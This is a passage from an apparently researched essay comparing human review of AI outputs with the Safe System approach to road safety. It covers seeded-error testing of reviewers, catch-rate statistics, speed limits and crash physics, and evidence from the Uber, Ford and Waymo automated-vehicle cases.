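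A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and in 27.2% after the researchers took it away, which is not a significant change.

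*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials outside medicine, in which 1,222 people worked on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After using AI, people performed worse without it and gave up more readily. The trials covered short tasks, so they don't show what happens over a career. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the clinical evidence, concludes that nobody has yet established how large or lasting such effects are. A deployer should therefore test for loss of skill rather than assume it, but can more or less assume that reviewers will find rare errors hard to catch.

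### Seeding errors among real cases

Each of these causes matters more in some jobs than in others, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes about automation bias. Testing one's own reviewers is therefore better than relying on a published catch rate from another workplace.

The seeded errors should resemble the ones the system makes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers planted the kinds of errors that language models had made in the same task. Participants corrected 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A test with only confused digits would have made review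 seem to work well.

Complaints, appeals and audits are good sources of realistic errors, and the organisation should report a separate catch rate for each type of error. Errors that somebody eventually found are probably easier to spot than those nobody has found, so the measured rate is likely to be somewhat too high.

Reviewers should see the seeded errors on their usual screen, and rejecting one should have the usual consequences. Beck and colleagues found that people who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure let more errors through, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. A test in which rejection takes one click will therefore overstate the catch rate for a job in which rejection requires filling in a form.

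The screen must also show enough information to reveal the error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents that work with files, and links 31 of them to approval prompts that told users too little. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything. If reviewers miss a seeded error that the prompt didn't reveal, the organisation should fix the prompt before it blames them for inattention.

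The organisation can fairly tell reviewers that it tests them with seeded errors, but they must not know when or in which cases. It should place the errors at random across the shift, so that the last hour counts as much as the first and any fall in the catch rate over time is easy to interpret. Approving a seeded error must have no real effect. Anthropic managed this by changing only the text of a prompt. A benefits office would need software that holds back any seeded decision before it reaches a claimant.

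Seeding many errors shortens the test but changes what it measures. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, mixing known images, which came with immediate feedback, among unlabelled ones. The share of cancerous cells stayed at 20% in the unlabelled images. When it rose from 20% to 50% in the known images, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images too, but raised more false alarms. Frequent errors with feedback may therefore help keep reviewers alert, but an organisation that uses them only during the test will measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers normally achieve.

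The organisation should record the reviewer's decision and the time taken for every case, seeded or not. Decisions on correct outputs matter because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. In the undersea experiment, participants found about 80% of the threats, but their false-alarm rate was between 72% and 80%. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a detection rate can fall because people have become worse at telling targets from non-targets or more reluctant to report a target. If false alarms fall along with catches, reluctance is the more likely explanation.

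False alarms can also overwhelm a review process. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 100,000 actions, and its reviewers catch half of the errors but wrongly reject 5% of the correct actions. They will reject about 5,000 actions to stop 50 errors. Staff who find that 99 of every 100 rejections were unnecessary will soon feel pressure to approve more.

The test needs repeating after some months of ordinary use, when reviewers have seen the system get thousands of cases right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises the question of whether a system update or a change of staff should also trigger a new test. Both probably should if the design depends on the result, since an updated model may make different mistakes and a new reviewer may miss different ones.

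### How many seeded errors are enough?

A catch rate from a sample is only an estimate. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For Anthropic's testers, *p* is 0.136 and *n* is 1,053, so the catch rate is 13.6% plus or minus 2 percentage points. A department whose reviewers catch 30 of 60 seeded errors has a catch rate of 50% plus or minus 13 points, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 60%. But the department can already rule out a catch rate of 90%, which may be all it needs to know before it changes the design. It would need about 385 seeded errors to narrow the margin to 5 points.

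Small tests are worse at detecting change. Suppose the same department seeds another 60 errors six months later and its reviewers catch 21, or 35%. The margin of error on the difference between the two tests is about 17 points, so the 15-point drop could be chance. A department that wants early warning of a decline needs to seed several hundred errors in each round, or seed them continuously.

The formula also requires each seeded error to be an independent piece of evidence. This was reasonable in Anthropic's trial, where each tester saw one dangerous command. If six reviewers see ten seeded errors each, each reviewer's results are correlated, because a careful reviewer tends to catch most of the errors and a careless one few. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation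 between one reviewer's results. With *m* at 10 and *r* at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 60 errors then give only as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 13 points to 21. Beck and colleagues allowed for a much smaller design effect of 1.25 when they planned their experiment.

Very high catch rates need a different calculation, because the formula gives a margin of error of zero when reviewers miss nothing. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all of *n* seeded errors would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 seeded errors if reviewers miss none, or about 470 if they miss one. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 with none missed.

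If an organisation seeds one error for every 100 real cases, it needs 30,000 real cases to test reviewers on 300 errors. Ten reviewers who each handle 100 cases a day would take 30 working days. A large agency could do this, but a small clinic could not. Most organisations will never be able to show that a deployment is safe if its safety depends on reviewers catching 99% of its errors.

### Signs that review is failing

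Between tests, the ordinary logs can give warning. The plainest sign is a decision made faster than anyone could read the file. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word case file takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds has not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several others:

- Review times fall while approval rates stay the same.
- Complex cases take no longer than simple ones.
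- Reviewers disagree with the system less and less often.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Review time is more useful for detecting a lack of review than for proving good review, because people can look at an error for a long time and still miss it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly.

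Near-total approval is a reason to investigate, but it proves nothing by itself. If a system gets 1 case in 1,000 wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 999 of them and a reviewer who never looks approves all 1,000. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Repeated approval may also mean that people have begun to supervise in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often, which their approvals alone would not have shown.

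Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers can use for other purposes, and that people learn to satisfy whatever measure they are judged by. If managers judge staff by time per case, staff can leave files open while they do something else. If managers count how often staff overrule the system, staff can reject a few cases at random. Seeded errors are harder to game as long as the organisation also counts false alarms, because random rejections raise the number of false alarms as well as the number of seeded errors caught.

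## How road safety limits the harm of a mistake

Road designers cannot measure how many hazards each driver will miss, and under the Safe System they don't need to. They assume that drivers will miss some, and work out what the resulting crash would do to a human body. The method that Tingvall and Haworth describe has three steps:

1. Find how much force a body can take without lasting injury.
2. List the kinds of crash that the road's layout allows.
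3. Lower speeds until people can survive the worst of those crashes, or rebuild the road so that it cannot happen.

Tingvall and Haworth put the highest acceptable speed at 30 km/h where a car can hit a pedestrian, 50 km/h where one car can hit another side-on, and 70 km/h where cars can meet head-on. Where none of these crashes is possible, they allow 100 km/h or more. All four figures assume well-designed cars and occupants who wear seat belts.

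Suppose a two-lane country road with a 90 km/h limit crosses another road and then runs through a village. By these figures, drivers should do no more than 70 on the open stretch, 50 at the crossroads and 30 in the village. To keep the 90 limit on the open stretch, the road authority has to put a barrier between the two directions. Tingvall and Haworth suggest rating every road this way, by its roadsides, lane separation, junctions and unprotected road users. The authority can then find the dangerous roads without waiting for people to die on them, and start with the busiest.

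One objection to slower roads is that journeys take longer. Two kilometres through the village take 4 minutes at 30 km/h and about 2½ at 50, a difference few people would mind. But thirty kilometres of open road take nearly 6 minutes longer at 70 than at 90, which matters to someone who drives it twice a day. Tingvall and Haworth answer that mobility should depend on safety, so a society that wants higher speeds can have them by paying for safer roads. This is a fair answer where the money exists, but a thinly populated district that cannot afford barriers is left with the slower road.

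### What a body can survive

The speedometer alone doesn't tell a designer how badly a crash will hurt someone. According to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by a British charity, the best predictor of injury is delta-v, the change in velocity that a person or vehicle undergoes in the crash. If two vehicles collide and move on together, the conservation of momentum gives the delta-v of the first one:

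delta-v of vehicle 1 = closing speed × mass of vehicle 2 ÷ (mass of vehicle 1 + mass of vehicle 2)

The closing speed is how fast two vehicles approach each other. When a car at 50 km/h hits the side of an identical stationary car, each has a delta-v of 25 km/h. When two identical cars meet head-on at 50 km/h each, the closing speed is 100 km/h and each has a delta-v of 50 km/h. If the cars instead weigh 1,200 kg and 1,800 kg, the lighter car's delta-v rises to 60 km/h and the heavier car's falls to 40 km/h. A pedestrian weighs so little beside a car that the pedestrian's delta-v is close to the car's speed. Similarly, when a car hits a lorry, the car's delta-v is close to the closing speed.

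Tingvall and Haworth had little crash data to check their limits against. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, a paper Tingvall co-wrote with Rizzi, Boström and others, describes the 1999 figures as aspirations. Later researchers have mostly looked for the speed at which 10% of crashes cause death or serious injury, and their answers differ a good deal. The Road Safety Foundation cites a 2016 Australian analysis that puts this speed at about 20 km/h for a pedestrian, and a 2022 analysis of German crashes that puts it at 29 km/h. For head-on crashes, the Australian figure is a delta-v of 30 km/h and the German one is equivalent to 56 km/h. The studies cover different cars and age groups, and they define a crash differently. Leaving out minor collisions raises the share of crashes that are serious.

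The Road Safety Foundation consulted a panel of experts and chose speeds well below the 1999 figure for head-on crashes. Rizzi and colleagues instead asked what speeds would be safe once every car on the road dates from 2030 or later.

| Possible crash | Tingvall and Haworth | Road Safety Foundation | Rizzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h | 20 mph (32 km/h), or 10 mph (16 km/h) where pedestrians are numerous or especially vulnerable | 40 km/h with clear sightlines, 5–7 km/h in pedestrian priority areas |
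| Car into the side of a car | 50 km/h | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40–60 km/h |
| Two cars head-on | 70 km/h | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 50–80 km/h |
| Neither side-on nor head-on | 100 km/h or more | Higher speeds may be safe | 100 km/h or more |

The Road Safety Foundation lowers its figure for side-on and head-on crashes to 20 mph where heavy goods vehicles share the road. Much of the British road network is far from meeting any of these standards.

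Rizzi and colleagues set the acceptable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because even a gentle knock can throw someone onto the road surface, yet they allow cars to travel at 40 km/h. They expect the car to brake by itself before it reaches the pedestrian, and to prevent the driver from going too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. That would be a hard limit, but it rests on expert judgement about future cars, and Rizzi and colleagues do not expect the least safe cars in Sweden's fleet to meet this standard until about 2050. The lower figures are therefore the appropriate ones for a street with today's traffic.

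Some people would still be seriously hurt at each of these speeds. The Road Safety Foundation explains that researchers chose a 10% risk partly because they have too few serious injuries at lower speeds to estimate smaller risks well. Rizzi and colleagues cite American data in which the risk of serious injury in a head-on crash is 10% at 53 km/h and 1% at 28 km/h, so a designer who wanted a 1% limit would have to roughly halve the speed. Averages also understate the risk to frail people. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* puts the average American pedestrian's risk of dying at 10% when the car is travelling at 24 mph (39 km/h) and 50% at 41 mph (65 km/h). But a 70-year-old's risk at any given speed is similar to that of a 30-year-old hit by a car travelling about 12 mph faster. A speed threshold based on the average adult is therefore too high for a street outside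 a care home.

### Why small changes in speed matter so much

A car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so a car travelling at 50 km/h has about 2.8 times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h.

The slower car is also less likely to hit anyone. Suppose a child runs into the road 14 metres ahead, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car covers 8.3 metres before the driver brakes and another 5 while braking, so it stops just short of the child. From 50 km/h, with the same mistake by the child and the same reaction by the driver, the car covers 13.9 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the child at almost full speed.

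Because speed affects both the number of crashes and their severity, deaths rise faster than energy does. Researchers often describe this with the power model:

deaths after = deaths before × (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)ⁿ

With an exponent *n* of 4, a 5% cut in mean speed reduces deaths by about 19%, since 0.95⁴ is 0.81. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of changes in speed limits and enforcement, and estimated a higher exponent of 5.5 for deaths and an exponent of 3.9 for injury accidents. With these exponents, the same 5% cut means about 25% fewer deaths and 18% fewer injury accidents.

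In one of their cases, South Australia lowered its urban default limit from 60 to 50 km/h. Mean speed on the affected roads fell only from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h, but deaths there fell by 37%. An exponent of 5.5 would have predicted a 32% fall. Conversely, when Hungary raised a limit from 80 to 90 km/h, mean speed rose by only about 2 km/h, but deaths rose by 13%.

The exponent for deaths is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 18 estimates, and a simpler way of averaging them gives 4.4. An alternative formula fits the data about as well. In this exponential model, the effect depends on how many km/h drivers slow down by, not on the percentage:

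deaths after = deaths before × e^(0.08 × change in mean speed in km/h)

The two models give similar estimates for fast roads but not for slow ones. Under the power model, a 5% cut in speed reduces deaths by 25% whatever the starting speed. Under the exponential model, the same cut reduces deaths by 27% from 80 km/h but by only 15% from 40 km/h. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik's earlier review of 115 studies, also found that changes in speed have smaller effects in towns than in the country, so the reduction in a city may be less than 25%.

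### Barriers, roundabouts and reminders

Lower speeds reduce the harm from every kind of crash. Other measures eliminate one kind of crash or replace it with a milder kind.

Sweden's best-known example is the 2+1 road, which has three lanes and a cable barrier between the two directions of traffic. The middle lane is for overtaking and alternates between the directions. A driver who falls asleep or reaches for a phone and drifts across the road hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. The crash damages the car but usually doesn't seriously injure the driver. Aarts cites an estimate that 4,000 km of these roads save 100 lives a year, but doesn't explain the calculation. Anna Vadeby's 2016 before-and-after study of narrow Swedish roads rebuilt this way is stronger evidence. Deaths and serious injuries fell by about half, while injury crashes of all kinds fell by only about a fifth, as one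 would expect if the design reduces the severity of crashes more than their number.

A roundabout limits the harm when a driver makes a mistake. At a crossroads, a driver who overlooks a red light or misjudges a gap can cause one car to hit the side of another at full speed. At a roundabout, everyone has to slow down and the cars meet at a shallow angle. Elvik pooled 44 studies in 2017 and found that converting a junction to a roundabout cuts fatal accidents by about 65% and injury accidents by about 40%. The effect on collisions that damage only the cars was unclear. Some of these reductions may be due to luck, because authorities tend to rebuild a junction after an unusually bad few years, and the next few would probably have been better anyway. Good studies correct for this, but not all 44 are good.

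Soft limits such as seat-belt reminders can also be effective, even though drivers can ignore them. Krafft and colleagues observed 3,000 Swedish drivers in a study published in 2006. In cars without a reminder, 82.3% wore their belts, compared with 93.0% in cars with a mild reminder and 98.9% in cars with a full one. Drivers of newer cars may be more careful in general, so the reminder may not explain the whole difference. Seat belts are also an easy case, because buckling up is a single action that takes two seconds and the reminder doesn't stop until the driver does it.

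### Do protected people take more risks?

If a barrier or seat belt makes drivers feel safer, they may drive faster or pay less attention, and so lose some of the protection. This is called risk compensation, and critics of Vision Zero have long cited it. The Swedish writer Mattias Ekelund argued in 1999 that when the state decides which risks are acceptable, people stop judging risks for themselves and become more careless in general, but nobody seems to have found an effect that broad.

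In some narrower cases, drivers do respond to a safety feature by taking more risks. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers who rode along noted riskier driving in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. The drivers had apparently offset the whole safety gain by driving faster and cornering more sharply. But when Cohen and Einav studied seat belt laws across American states in 2003, they found that deaths fell as more people wore belts, with no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

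A plausible explanation is that people compensate for protection they notice and can benefit from. Better brakes let a taxi driver arrive sooner. A seat belt gives no benefit until a crash, and a roundabout keeps drivers from speeding up even if they want to. The evidence is suggestive and comes from different kinds of study, so designers shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

Risk compensation threatens the results for barriers and roundabouts less than it might seem, because those studies counted deaths and injuries on roads in use. If drivers on 2+1 roads became sleepier or more careless behind the barrier, Vadeby's figures already include the resulting harm, and deaths and serious injuries still fell by half. Risk compensation is a greater concern for a new measure tested only in a laboratory or a computer model.

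### Lower limits in Wales and Belfast

A speed limit of 30 km/h or 20 mph allows for mistakes by both a pedestrian who steps out without looking and a driver who sees them late. Setting a lower limit is much cheaper than rebuilding a street, but it protects people only if drivers slow down.

In September 2023, Wales lowered its default speed limit on most built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph. Average speed on the main roads that authorities monitored fell from about 29 to 25 mph. In the first eighteen months, police recorded roughly a quarter fewer casualties on roads with 20 and 30 mph limits than in an equal period before the change. This comparison has no matched group of unchanged streets, so some of the fall may have other causes.

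The fall is smaller than the 44% or so that the power model predicts with the exponent of 3.9 for injury accidents. But Elvik and colleagues also mention older British studies of speed cameras, on roads with similar speeds, that found exponents of 1.4 to 1.5, which would give a fall of about 19%. The Welsh figures therefore fit the view that speed matters somewhat less in towns, and a planner elsewhere would do better to expect a fall of a fifth or a quarter than one of nearly half.

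Belfast had tried something similar in 2016, with a 20 mph limit on 76 city-centre streets, but relied mostly on signs. Ruth Hunter and colleagues compared these streets with others nearby over three years. Average speed had dropped by only 0.2 mph after one year and 0.8 mph after three, so there was little reason to expect fewer injuries, and the researchers found no significant change in collisions or casualties.

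Nearly 470,000 people, in a country of about three million, signed a petition to reverse the Welsh limit, and the government later let councils return some roads to 30 mph. Many objected to the lost time, but some critics of Vision Zero object that it restricts freedom. The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk has argued that a device such as an alcohol interlock restricts people more than a law does, because they can break a law and accept the penalty, while the interlock makes the act impossible. The same is true of hard limits in general. The usual reply is that speeding and drunk drivers endanger other people, who did not choose the risk. That seems right for speed limits and interlocks. It works less well for seat belts and bicycle helmets, which mainly protect the wearer, so a government that requires them has to defend some degree of paternalism.

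### National results

Road deaths in Sweden fell by 59%, from 541 in 1997, the year of the Vision Zero bill, to 223 in 2019. They first rose to about 590 in 2000, then dropped to 266 by 2010. They have declined only slowly since, and stayed between about 200 and 230 a year from 2020 to 2024. A small part of the drop is due to the figures excluding suicides from 2010 onwards. The timing fits the idea that changes to roads and cars reduced deaths, since the barriers took years to build, but it would fit other explanations too.

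Road deaths also fell across the 27 countries now in the EU, from about 51,000 in 2001 to under 23,000 in 2019, a drop of roughly 55%. Many of these countries had no Safe System policy for most of that time. The comparison is not quite fair to Sweden, because it started from a much lower death rate, where further progress is harder, and other countries copied some of its measures. Still, Vision Zero does not account for the whole 59%, partly because cars improved everywhere. Elvik and colleagues report that cars with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, accounted for 1% of the distance driven in Norway in 1996 and 86% in 2018.

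Norway adopted Vision Zero around 2000. According to Aarts, its road deaths fell by 2.1% a year over the previous three decades and by 6.1% a year from 2001 to 2017. Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, put the fall over that period at 68.6% for deaths and 50.5% for serious injuries. The faster decline after the policy began is better evidence for it than a fall alone would be, but cars also gained stability control in the same years, which may explain part of the change.

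Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, tried to isolate the effect of the approach itself. They defined simple measures of its main elements in Norway and tested whether changes in these tracked changes in the number of people killed or seriously injured. The results were broadly what the theory predicts. Elvik and Nævestad say that their models cannot establish cause, but still conclude that the approach has "highly likely" brought a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have seen. That conclusion draws on more than the models, and it is reasonable given separate evidence that barriers, roundabouts and lower speeds save lives. A policy that produces more of them should save lives too. But the conclusion covers only Norway, a rich country with good roads and careful records.

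The closest thing to an estimate of what would have happened without a road safety programme comes from the Netherlands. Aarts describes an evaluation by Weijermars and Wegman, who added up the expected effects of the measures in the Dutch programme. They calculated that there were 30% fewer road deaths in 2007 than there would have been without the programme, and that its benefits were two to four times its costs.

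That last figure bears on the economists' objection to Vision Zero. Elvik himself argued in 1999 that eliminating road deaths could cost so much that less money would be left for preventing other deaths, and overall mortality would rise. Judy Green gave an example of the general worry in a 2017 post on the blog Cost of Living. If perfect safety made trains too expensive, people would switch to cars and more of them would die. Elvik's calculation assumed that lost income translates into deaths at a known rate, which is doubtful, but the underlying point is sound. A road authority with a fixed budget will let more people die than it needs to if it puts a barrier on an almost empty road while a busier one still lacks it. Planners following Vision Zero can use costs to decide what to build first and still refuse to treat the remaining deaths as acceptable. The Dutch figures suggest that such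 a programme can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, at least while many of the cheaper improvements are still to be made.

Critics also say that zero is impossible, and that an impossible goal discourages the people working towards it. They are right that a whole country can't reach zero and stay there. The Road Safety Foundation points out that someone can suffer a lasting injury just by falling over in the street, and Sweden's progress since 2010 doesn't suggest that zero is close. But engineers can use even an unreachable goal to identify which roads still need work, and there is little evidence that this one has discouraged anyone. Sweden also set an interim target of no more than 220 deaths by 2020. On a smaller scale, zero does sometimes happen. Helsinki, with almost 700,000 people and a 30 km/h limit on more than half of its streets, had no road deaths from July 2024 to July 2025.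 One such year in one city is partly luck, but it would be much less likely in a city with 50 km/h streets.

### Places where deaths did not fall

Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and aimed to end traffic deaths by 2025. Instead, annual deaths rose from under 200 in 2015 to more than 300 in 2023. Deaths also rose across the United States during the pandemic, and American cars have grown larger and heavier, so the city is not solely responsible for the increase. But a city audit in 2025 found poor coordination between departments and incomplete support for the programme.

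Adoption was weak in Los Angeles. It was also weak in Belfast, where the signs went up but speeds stayed much the same. *The Vision Zero Handbook*, edited by Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), accepts that setting the goal is not enough, and that results come when people apply it systematically. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025) reviewed 106 studies in *Nullvisjonen og Safe System* and found that what governments do in the name of Vision Zero or the Safe System often doesn't match the principles, partly because it is not always clear how to put them into practice.

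New York adopted Vision Zero in 2014 and put some of the effort into policing. The researcher Do Jun Lee reports that in 2017 the city confiscated 923 electric bicycles, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses over them, although these bicycles caused few injuries. This policing is close to the older approach of correcting road users, and it does nothing to make mistakes on the street less harmful.

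If every failure is blamed on the people who applied the method, no result could show that the method is wrong. To avoid this, a city can measure how fully it has applied the method separately from how many people die. Aarts recommends performance indicators such as the shares of drivers who keep to the limit and who are sober, and the share of vehicles that meet current safety standards. A city could add the mean speed on each type of street and the number of junctions where a side-on crash above 50 km/h is still possible. If these indicators hardly change, as in Belfast, a lack of results is little evidence against the method. If speeds fall and barriers go up but people keep dying at the same rate, the method has failed there. On roads where researchers have checked both, deaths and injuries have generally fallen along with speed, although by less in towns than on fast rural roads.

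## Which lessons from roads apply to AI

Barriers and lower speeds protect drivers whose attention fails. Whether a similar approach can protect people from an AI system's mistakes depends on how alike the two problems are. The comparison is fairly direct for AI that drives. In *How to make roads safer for AVs*, Fraade-Blanar applies the Safe System to automated vehicles, reasoning that their software makes mistakes, as human drivers do, and that roads should be designed to limit the harm from those mistakes too. Most AI systems have nothing to do with driving, and the comparison needs more care for them.

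Rules that require human oversight and the Safe System both accept that mistakes happen, but they deal with them at different points.

| | Rules that require oversight | Safe System |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about people | A competent reviewer with authority and support can notice and correct errors | Careful people still make mistakes |
| Where it acts | Mainly between the system's output and its effect | In the design of roads, vehicles and speeds, before anyone makes a mistake |
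| What it measures | Mostly the reviewer's training, powers and information | Deaths and serious injuries, and conditions such as speed that lead to them |
| When someone lapses | The error takes effect unless another safeguard stops it | A crash may still happen, but it should not kill or seriously injure anyone |

The contrast between road safety and AI oversight is less sharp in practice. Article 9 of the AI Act puts design before oversight, and the Safe System approach still expects drivers to obey the law. Oversight rules also serve purposes that a crash barrier cannot, such as accountability. But if an organisation has added a reviewer and little else, a single lapse by that reviewer is enough for an error to do its full damage.

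### What stands in for crash energy?

Haddon looked past the driver's mistake to the energy that injures people. An AI system that refuses a loan or deletes a file doesn't transfer energy to anyone, so a designer needs another way to describe how much harm one mistake can do. Four quantities seem to cover most of it, and a designer can often put a bound on each:

1. The size of one action, meaning the most money, data or medicine that a single command can affect.
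2. The number of people an error can reach, including through other copies of the system.
3. The time before anyone notices.
4. How hard the action is to undo.

Suppose a payroll company's AI agent updates bank details for 2,000 employees, and a fault makes it enter wrong account numbers before payday. Without limits, all 2,000 could miss a month's wages. If the agent is just as inaccurate but can change only 20 accounts a day, and a separate program checks the changes against employees' own requests every two days, the fault can affect about 40 people. If the company also keeps a reserve to pay them the same day, most will be annoyed but still able to pay the rent.

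An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. The hospital's thirty-day holding area for deleted patient records would be little use to an organisation that audits once a year.

System safety, the engineering field that studies accidents in software-controlled systems, offers similar advice. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists three principles from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, for systems that people and software control together. Operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, be able to act in small steps with enough time and feedback, and be able to see their errors while they can still reverse them. Small steps limit the size of each action, and making errors visible and reversible helps people notice them sooner and repair them more easily.

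The four quantities are only an analogy. Researchers have measured how the risk of injury in a crash rises with speed, but nobody has shown that halving the number of people an AI error can reach halves the serious harm. It might reduce the harm by more than half, since a hospital can phone one patient to rebuild a lost medication list but can't phone ten thousand in a week. A designer shouldn't multiply the four into a risk score, but can use them to look for anything that has no bound.

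### Cars that rely on a supervising driver

Partly automated cars provide the closest evidence from roads about how well people can supervise AI. They steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while a driver watches the road and takes over when necessary.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it lost the history of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and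 to rely on the operator instead. The operator was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with trusting an automated system, and criticised Uber for removing safeguards. Uber had stopped sending a second operator in its test cars, and Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

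Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on and no response from the operator. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Still, the braking system was a standard feature that didn't need the operator's attention, and it would probably have saved her.

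Streaming a show at work is arguably worse than a lapse, because the operator was not doing the job in good faith. But a tired operator could have put the pedestrian in the same danger, and automatic braking would have worked equally well in either case.

A single crash can't show how supervised automation performs in general. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared the crash records of Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with neither, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer. Partial automation may not have caused the extra reduction, because IIHS (2024) also found it on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The differences were greatest in the dark, and cars with partial automation were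 more likely to have good headlights, which may explain part of the gap. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on the one kind of crash the researchers could compare.

The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, and the researchers could not tell whether drivers had the system switched on when they crashed. The evidence for features that act by themselves in an emergency is stronger. Bundles of such features on Mazda cars cut insurance claims by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance Claims* (2026). Automatic braking acts only when there is danger, whereas partial automation takes over the ordinary driving that keeps a person alert.

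Automatic safeguards also have limits, as two crashes in 2024 showed. In each, a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The crashes killed three people. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (NTSB, 2026) lists several design faults. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for Ford's distraction alert, and the monitoring system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in front of it. Drivers could also switch off automatic braking, or set the car to cruise at up to 20 mph over the speed limit. One of the drivers who crashed had been drinking and was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

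Automatic braking might not have prevented either crash, because it probably could not handle a stationary car at night and at that speed. The NTSB therefore recommended national guidelines that include maximum speeds for such systems, based on what they can handle, as well as braking that stays on. The speed cap keeps the car at speeds where its other safeguards work.

### Taxis with no driver to supervise

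Driverless taxis have so far crashed less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, they had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the taxis did slightly worse than people. The researchers had to judge which minor incidents a human driver would have reported. Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its competitors.

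Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. By June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 3 such crashes instead of an expected 58. Waymo chose the method, but the company uses crash reports that the government requires and publishes enough detail for others to check its results. A peer-reviewed paper by its researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles.

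These results show that a system can be safer than the average human driver without someone constantly watching the road. The studies of partial automation give little reason to think that a driver's supervision makes a limited system safe. The results don't show that supervision makes an AI system worse, because neither set of studies compares the same system with and without a supervisor, and Waymo's taxis and privately owned Fords differ in sensors, software, owners and routes.

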